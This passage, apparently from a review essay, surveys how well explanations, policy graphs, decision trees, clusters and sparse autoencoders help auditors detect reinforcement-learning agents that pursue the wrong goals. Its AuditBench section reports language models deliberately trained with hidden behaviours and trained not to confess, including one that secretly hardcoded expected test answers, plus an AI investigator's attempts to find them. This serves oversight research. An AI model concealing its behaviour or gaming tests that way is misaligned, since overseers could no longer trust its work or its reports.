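Huber and colleagues used a better image generator on a harder task. They trained three Pac-Man agents on different rewards, so that one mainly hunted blue ghosts, one went for power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five important moments for each agent and picked up to two of six listed objects as most important to its strategy. People who saw only the moments averaged 0.8 out of 3 points. Those who also saw images made with Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and those who saw images from the new generator instead averaged 1.65.

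This understanding didn't help them choose an agent for a purpose. When Huber and colleagues asked which of two agents would score more points or survive longer, the groups did about equally well. In Pac-Man, an aggressive agent can earn a lot by eating blue ghosts, so the agent that survives longer may not score more, though people often assume it will. An auditor who correctly reads "avoids ghosts" in a vocabulary could make the same mistake about what the agent will achieve.

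*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Huber et al., 2022) reports slightly better results for explanations built from values. Participants saw bar charts that split an agent's Q-values by reward component, and they ranked the components by how much the agent prioritised them. They earned 60% of the possible points, against 37% in an earlier study of saliency maps, although the tasks were not identical. But the charts named the components in advance, and a chart for CoinRun would have only one bar, labelled "coin".

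### When counterfactuals didn't help

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) tested counterfactual explanations of car crashes in a highway driving simulation. Their program looks back over the agent's last few actions and finds a similar sequence that would have avoided the crash. Sixty participants studied ten crashes with explanations. Half saw which action to change and what to do instead, while the other half saw only which action to change. Everyone then had to diagnose nine new crashes without explanations.

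The fuller explanations made no real difference. Participants who saw them identified the action to change in 42.59% of cases, against 42.22% for the other group, and found a correct alternative in 17.03%, against 18.5%.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Both groups received explanations, so the study doesn't show how people would have done without them. The test was also harder than the one in the Space Invaders study, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new crashes and reason about a sequence of actions. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that this complexity is why the counterfactuals didn't help. Still, the highway test is closer to an auditor's task of predicting what an agent will do in new situations.

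Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, found a large benefit on a different task. They trained agents to make coffee in a small simulated world that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agents failed. Participants had to work out what had changed. Some also saw generated images of how the world would have had to look for the agent to act correctly. Of the 70 participants, those who saw the images were right 64.9% of the time, and those who didn't were right 26.5% of the time.

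One of the four failures involved something like a spurious concept. When the researchers removed an object that the recipe didn't require, the agent failed, presumably because it had learned to rely on that object in training. Only 10 of the 37 people with images identified the cause, and only 1 of the 33 without them. In the other three cases, between 62% and 86% of the people with images were right. Participants may have found it hard to believe that an irrelevant object could matter, but an auditor has to consider that possibility when an agent values walls.

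### Confidence is a poor guide

In the Ms. Pacman experiment, participants also rated how sure they were of each answer. The table shows how many answers they marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Confident answers, out of 400 | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 271 | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 180 | 37% |
| Next action | 220 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24% |

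With the videos, people who felt surer were generally more accurate. With the next-action descriptions, people were least accurate when they felt very confident, getting 10 of 48 answers right. Ratings of the explanations were also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Participants rated their understanding of the videos at 3.56 out of 5 and of the next-action descriptions at 3.50, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. They gave the chart of expected rewards the lowest ratings, yet their accuracy with it was the second highest.

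Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, that there were no attention checks after the introductory questions, and that the agents sometimes played badly, which could have made their goals harder to recognise. These weaknesses could all have lowered accuracy, but they don't explain why people remained so sure of their answers.

The other studies also found that people's opinions of explanations did not always match how well they performed. In the highway study, people who saw the fuller explanations became more confident and rated them as more useful, but were no better at diagnosing crashes. In the Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues, people who saw the better images understood the agents more accurately but were no more satisfied than people who saw none. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual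 abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least 68.2% of users felt more confident after asking "what if" questions about an agent, but given these other results, it is hard to know whether those users had learned anything true.

### Can people read a policy graph?

None of these experiments used a vocabulary built by APG Gen or Decision-Relevant Selection. Topin and Veloso intended people to examine their graphs, for instance to look for loops or frequently used paths. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) tested one of these graphs on online workers without assuming any knowledge of machine learning.

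The task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Participants saw a picture of the car and a graph of the agent's policy. They first had to find the group of states that matched the picture. The researchers then told them the right group and asked what the car would do next.

| Graph | Found the right group | Predicted the next action |
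|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% |

The main difference was probably the labels. CAPS describes each group in words, such as "high up on the left slope", while the graph from Topin and Veloso had no worded labels in this test. The poor result shows that people struggle with an unlabelled diagram, and they might do better if the same graph had labels naming its features. The questions were also about the next action, so a person could answer both correctly without knowing the agent's goal.

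CAPS is partly value-derived, because it groups states using the agent's value estimates and actions as well as the states themselves. But it then labels each group with the user-supplied conditions that hold in a large enough share of its states, whether or not the agent responds to those conditions. In CoinRun's training levels, the label for the last group would probably be something like "near the coin and near the wall". The reader would still have to guess whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the wall.

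More recent work on policy summaries has addressed other questions. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) found that their summaries helped people answer questions about teams of agents. However, the summaries describe the order of tasks and which agents cooperate on them, not what the agents value.

### Who writes the list of goals?

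An auditor may have much less information than the participants in these studies had. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, the right goal was always one of the four options. In the coffee experiment, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. In Space Invaders, participants knew that one agent was faulty, had a normal agent to compare it with, and had only four objects to consider.

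For CoinRun, an auditor's list would have to include "reach the end of the level" as well as "collect the coin". Without the first option, a reader forced to choose would probably pick the coin, because the explanation of an agent that runs towards the end of the level also fits that goal well. Someone therefore has to think of the wrong goal before readers can choose it. An auditor could add a "none of these" option, but the Ms. Pacman results suggest that many people would still choose a sensible goal.

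The lack of a normal agent for comparison is just as serious. Suppose readers of an explanation recognise 90% of faulty agents and wrongly suspect 10% of sound ones, and that 50 agents in 1,000 are faulty. They would flag 45 faulty agents and 95 sound ones, so about two thirds of their warnings would be false. The Space Invaders study can't show the real rate of false warnings, because every participant knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty.

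## How can an auditor find what the agent ignores?

An auditor who can't rely on a vocabulary to show what it omits can test the agent directly. The procedure proposed below draws on the evidence about correlated features, state abstraction and goal misgeneralization. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. List the features that the intended objective depends on, along with anything that usually accompanies them in training.
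2. Create states in which those features vary independently.
3. Switch each feature on or off while keeping the rest of the state fixed, and record how the learned value and the agent's action change.
4. Group the states twice, once by learned value and once by the true value, which follows from the intended reward.
5. Look for states that one grouping merges and the other separates.

When two states have different true values but the same learned value, the agent is ignoring a difference that matters. The reverse case, where only the learned values differ, shows that the agent has a spurious concept. The auditor has to derive the true values from the intended reward, because anything missing from a faulty training reward would also be missing from values based on it.

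### The procedure on the coin-and-wall example

In the coin-and-wall example, the designers reward coins but the critic values walls. Step 3 gives these results:

| Change to the state | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Add a coin, no wall present | 0 | +10 |
| Add a coin, wall present | 0 | +10 |
| Add a wall, no coin present | +10 | 0 |
| Add a wall, coin present | +10 | 0 |

Grouping by learned value puts "neither" with "coin only" and "wall only" with "both". Grouping by true value instead puts "neither" with "wall only" and "coin only" with "both". The coin is an ignored feature because only the true value differs between "neither" and "coin only". Between "neither" and "wall only", only the learned value differs, so the wall is a spurious concept.

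Comparing the groups is not enough, because groups don't record the size or direction of a difference in value. An agent with a learned value of 2 × C sorts the four states into the same groups as the true value does, although it gives coins only a fifth of their true value. An agent with a learned value of −10 × C also produces the same groups, although it would avoid coins. Step 3 reveals both faults. The groups are still useful when an auditor has only a set of recorded states and can't switch one feature at a time.

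The auditor should also look at each change separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. This happened when the value depended on having exactly one of two features.

Recording actions adds nothing here because this agent acts the same way in all four states. The auditor would need states where the coin and the wall lie in different directions, because an actor's behavior may not match its critic's values, as when the CoinRun agent ran straight through the end wall.

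Switching each of ten features once in 100 sampled states takes only 1,100 evaluations of the critic, including the original states. Building realistic states and working out their true values would probably take much more effort.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

An auditor can carry out the first step by describing everything on the screen in human terms, without asking what the agent values. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents, called SCoBots, that receive only such descriptions of a game. A program lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. Human-written functions then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions based on these properties and relations, and an algorithm converts the network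 into a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that leads to an action.

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between their vertical positions is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

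Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores for both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. The ordinary networks' reasoning had looked sensible because importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles.

To fix the fault, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. The new agents could play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. This fix works only if the agent doesn't need the concept. It wouldn't help the agent that collects too many keys, because that agent needs keys to open chests.

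The program calculated relations between all the objects, so nobody had to suspect the opponent's paddle in advance. But someone still had to notice that the distance between the paddles was an odd basis for a decision. It is also less clear than in CoinRun that the agent had the wrong goal. Hiding the opponent removes the agent's main source of information, so random play could just mean that the agent had become incompetent. Another version of the game, in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball, is closer to the second step of the procedure because it separates the paddle from the ball while keeping both visible.

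Delfosse and colleagues also found a badly written reward in the game Kangaroo. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but agents could score more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. An auditor who calculated true values from the game's points would find nothing wrong. The researchers fixed the behaviour by adding a reward based on the distance to the young kangaroo.

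These concepts have limits too. Ms. Pacman takes place in a maze, which a list of objects and the distances between them doesn't describe.

### A decision tree with no goal in it

A tree extracted from a network may not behave like the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) measured this mismatch by comparing each trained model's reward with that of the tree extracted from it. For small trees, the difference was about 3.4 standard deviations, and researchers usually count anything above 0.8 as large. The paper's method, SYMPOL, trains the decision tree itself, so the tree that people read is the policy that acts. With SYMPOL, the difference was about 0.02.

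The paper tests whether such a tree can reveal a wrong goal in DistShift, a gridworld where the agent must get past lava to reach a goal square. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent saw a three-by-three area, and each test in the tree checked whether a particular object was at a particular position in that area. The agent solved the task, but its tree had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, not to look for the goal.

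When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but that would have been harder to predict from inspecting the networks. The researchers then trained a new tree with the goal and lava in random places. It learned to recognise the goal square and walk into it, and it solved the altered levels.

In this example, a reader was able to learn from an omission because the goal square was available as a candidate and the reader knew it belonged in the tree. The researchers also knew that DistShift was designed to test this kind of failure, so the example doesn't show how often someone would notice the problem unprompted. As in Pong, the agent got stuck rather than competently pursuing a different goal.

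Readable trees can also perform worse than neural networks. In the MiniGrid tasks, SYMPOL did about as well as neural networks or better, but in LunarLander, where the agent controls a spacecraft's descent, it averaged −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. An auditor will often have to examine an agent that a small tree could not replace.

### Judging the explanation of a learned reward

In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) have a tester judge a learned reward function instead of a policy. A program first learns the reward from pairs of recorded trajectories, each pair labeled to show which trajectory was better. In their example, a driver always stops for people walking dogs, but the recordings never show a dog crossing alone. Several rewards therefore fit the recordings equally well, including one for stopping only for people and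 one for stopping for people or dogs.

The tester chooses a familiar state, and the program reports the state's reward and how much each feature contributes to it. If the contributions look wrong, the tester either supplies the right ones or picks the better of two explanations, each generated from a different candidate reward. The program then updates its estimate of the reward and repeats these steps until every explanation passes.

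A low contribution from "dog" in a familiar scene is enough to reveal the problem, so the tester doesn't have to imagine a dog crossing alone. But this works only if "dog" is one of the features and the tester knows that dogs should count.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s), its gradient with respect to the features is the list of weights, w. Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, and the gradient measures how fast the reward changes with each feature. One correct explanation from the tester therefore reveals the whole reward function. A saliency map shows only the size of each weight, so with five features, up to 2⁵ = 32 combinations of plus and minus signs remain possible.

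The experiments covered five simulated tasks in which the recordings omitted something or some features always occurred together. The table shows how agents did in new test levels when the tester chose between pairs of explanations. The first four rows show average penalties, so lower is better, and the last shows average reward.

| Task | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
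|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water World | 6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dog Walk | 4.19 | 2.01 | 15.6 | 2.00 |
| Lava Land | 7.72 | 2.50 | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| Road navigation | 6.20 | 4.41 | 4.51 | 3.58 |
| Coin Rush (reward) | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Lava Land is the clearest test of an ignored feature, because the training recordings contained no lava. Feedback on gradients was enough for the agent to match the best possible result. Saliency maps showed that lava was important but not whether it was good or bad. In Dog Walk, this ambiguity made the agent do much worse than it did without explanations. APG Gen also discards the sign when it ranks features, so an auditor using it should look at the values in each group as well as the names.

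More trajectories from the same source didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on new levels stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories for rewards that were weighted sums, and beyond 1,024 for more complex rewards.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work with people. The feedback appears to have been computed from the true reward, and studies of human readers suggest that real testers would make many more mistakes. The method would also be harder to apply to a critic whose only input is an image, because the gradient would give a number for each pixel instead of one for each feature, such as "dog" or "lava".

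### Which questions are enough?

*Value Alignment Verification* asks how a tester could prove that an agent has the right goal with as few questions as possible. It counts an agent as aligned if every policy that is best under the agent's reward is also best under the tester's. The main theorem assumes that both rewards are weighted sums of the same k known features, and that the agent acts optimally for its own reward. Any one of four kinds of question is then enough:

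| The tester can ask for | How this settles the question |
|---|---|
| The agent's reward weights | The tester checks them directly |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k answers are enough to solve for the weights |
| Its V and Q | The tester subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q to get the reward, then solves for the weights |
| Its preferences between trajectories | Each answer rules out some weights, until only aligned ones remain |

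To check a set of weights w′, the tester takes each state s, each action a that is best under the tester's own reward, and each worse action b. The weights pass if

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

in every case. Here Φ(s, a) stands for the successor features of action a under the tester's best policy. The formula checks that the agent would also prefer a to b.

Asking only which action the agent takes can't prove alignment, partly because the agent might act differently the next time it is in the same state. Tests that use the other kinds of question can be very short. In a small gridworld with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two questions about preferences were enough. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, one six-question test identified aligned agents perfectly, but a test based on real people's preferences was only 72% accurate in a pilot study.

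The assumption that the tester and the agent share features is critical for an auditor. Suppose the tester's list contains only "coin", while the agent's reward is 10 for a wall and nothing for a coin. The tester asks for the reward in a state with both, gets 10, and wrongly concludes that the coin has a weight of 10, so the agent passes the test.

If the list also contains "wall", the same answer shows only that the two weights add up to 10. To separate them, the tester has to ask about a state outside training, such as a coin without a wall, where the agent's reward is 0. The coin's weight must then be 0 and the wall's 10, so the agent fails.

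*Value Alignment Verification* calls shared features its "biggest assumption" but argues that this assumption may be reasonable. The features can be complex and learned by a neural network, and other researchers have developed robots that detect when their features can't explain a person's feedback and request new ones. Such detection might not help here, because if every example pairs a coin with a wall, "wall" fully explains the feedback and the robot has no reason to request another feature.

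Another theorem in the paper, which doesn't assume known features, shows that two questions could be enough to check an agent across every environment with the same states and reward, even if the actions and their effects differ. But the tester would have to build special environments and see the agent's best policy in each one. A trained network doesn't work out a new best policy when it enters a new environment, so the theorem doesn't apply to an agent like the one in CoinRun.

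Mahmud and colleagues criticise this kind of verification for checking values only in situations that occur during training. The criticism is too harsh if the theorem's assumptions hold, because an auditor who knows the weights can calculate the reward in any state. It is fair when the list of features is incomplete or the available states don't vary the features independently.

### Finding features nobody listed

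An auditor can sometimes discover that a list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. One way is to run the agent in varied states and compare its value estimates with the intended reward it then collects. If the agent's estimate near a coin is 10 but it collects 0 because of a hazard it ignores, the gap shows that something is wrong. The auditor can then look for what such states have in common.

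This check can miss lost opportunities. Suppose an agent that values only walls is near a coin with no wall nearby. It expects 0 and, if it ignores the coin, collects 0, so there is no gap, even though a better agent would have collected 10. To find this error, the auditor would have to compare the agent with one that pursues the intended reward, or find the best possible result another way.

Candidate concepts can also come from the agent's own network. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) takes them from the encoder, the part of the network that turns an observation into a list of numbers. A program records these numbers during play and uses them to group similar states into clusters, each of which becomes a concept. The grouping doesn't use the learned value, so two states that the agent values alike can still end up in different clusters.

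Pravetz tested this on agents that play Go on a seven-by-seven board, with 64 clusters per agent. A new policy that saw only the cluster number won 99.1% of its games, about the same as the original agent. Replacing the cluster number with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests, so the clusters affected the policy's decisions. A cluster's frequency was a poor guide to its importance. Playing random moves in the most common cluster, which covered 33% of states, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, but doing so in a cluster that covered 15.4% lowered it by 48.2 points.

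The clusters have no names, so a person has to look at the states in each one and guess what they share. The clusters also depend on the random seed. When Pravetz repeated the clustering with different seeds, agreement between the results scored 0.214 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. A more lenient measure gave 0.587, so some structure persisted.

Clusters can also lose information that the network has. In Breakout, where the agent has to track a moving ball, one original agent earned 15.1 points per life, but a policy given only its clusters earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the clusters grouped similar-looking frames even when the ball's motion called for opposite actions. The original agent played well using the same encoder, so the encoder had presumably kept some information about the ball's motion that the clusters discarded.

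Good performance doesn't guarantee a useful vocabulary either. Another Go agent's encoder put every board position it encountered in play into a single cluster, so its vocabulary had only one term. The policy built on that cluster still won 98% of its games, apparently because always giving the same response was enough to beat this opponent.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for finer distinctions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains the need for one in networks that control robots, where no single number in the network's activity has a meaning a person can name. The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder converts the activity h into a code z, a longer or shorter list of numbers that are almost all zero, and a decoder uses the code to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

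‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + ⋯)

where the numbers in the code can't be negative. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. A person then looks at the situations that activate each feature and tries to name it.

This formula has no term for reward or value, so a sparse autoencoder could find a coin that the network represents but the critic assigns no value to. A value-derived vocabulary would leave that coin out.

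In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent that had to sort objects into buckets by shape and ignore their colour and position. Using only features that indicated a given concept at least 80% of the time, they could detect the chosen shape in 78.5% of the decisions where it was present, and the chosen bucket in all of them. But when they combined all the features for a bucket, the combination was right only about half the time.

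The experiment comes close to showing whether an auditor could find ignored features, but Tan and colleagues report results only for shapes and buckets, not for colour, the feature an auditor would want to know about. Their training formula also includes a term for predicting the agent's choice of action. That term favours features that affect behaviour, so it could make the autoencoder less likely to keep a feature that the agent ignores.

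### An audit of language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, using language models, of whether such features help an auditor. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

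The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

The autoencoder helped a lot with one model, which had a hidden scepticism towards laws regulating AI. Using conversation alone, the investigator found this scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs. The autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the investigator then found the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs. Other tools did better still on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

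In another case, a model secretly wrote programs that contained the expected answers to tests instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An auditor who has the right feature still has to form the right hypothesis.

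A stronger investigator might do better than the one Sheshadri and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. But they deliberately trained each behaviour into its model, and they warn that this may make the behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. These audits also looked for things that the models did, and features that a model ignores should be harder to find.

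### When the network doesn't represent the feature

Clusters and sparse autoencoders can describe only what is in the network's activity. Two states that produce identical activity in the layer under study get the same cluster and sparse code. An agent trained only on coins next to walls is unlikely to learn to represent coins and walls separately, and one that never saw a hazard is unlikely to learn to represent it at all.

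An auditor who has already thought of a feature can check whether the network represents it. In CoinRun, for example, the auditor could train a probe to detect coins from the network's activity, using levels where coins and walls appear separately. If the probe works on new levels, the network carries information about coins even if the critic doesn't use it. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be in another layer or in a form the probe can't detect.

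Someone has to label the coins to train the probe, so the probe can't discover a feature that nobody has considered. Candidates for features that the network doesn't represent have to come from outside the agent. People who know the task can suggest some, and a language model can propose others, as it can for the concept banks that Raman and colleagues use. The auditor can then add these candidates to the list and switch them one at a time.
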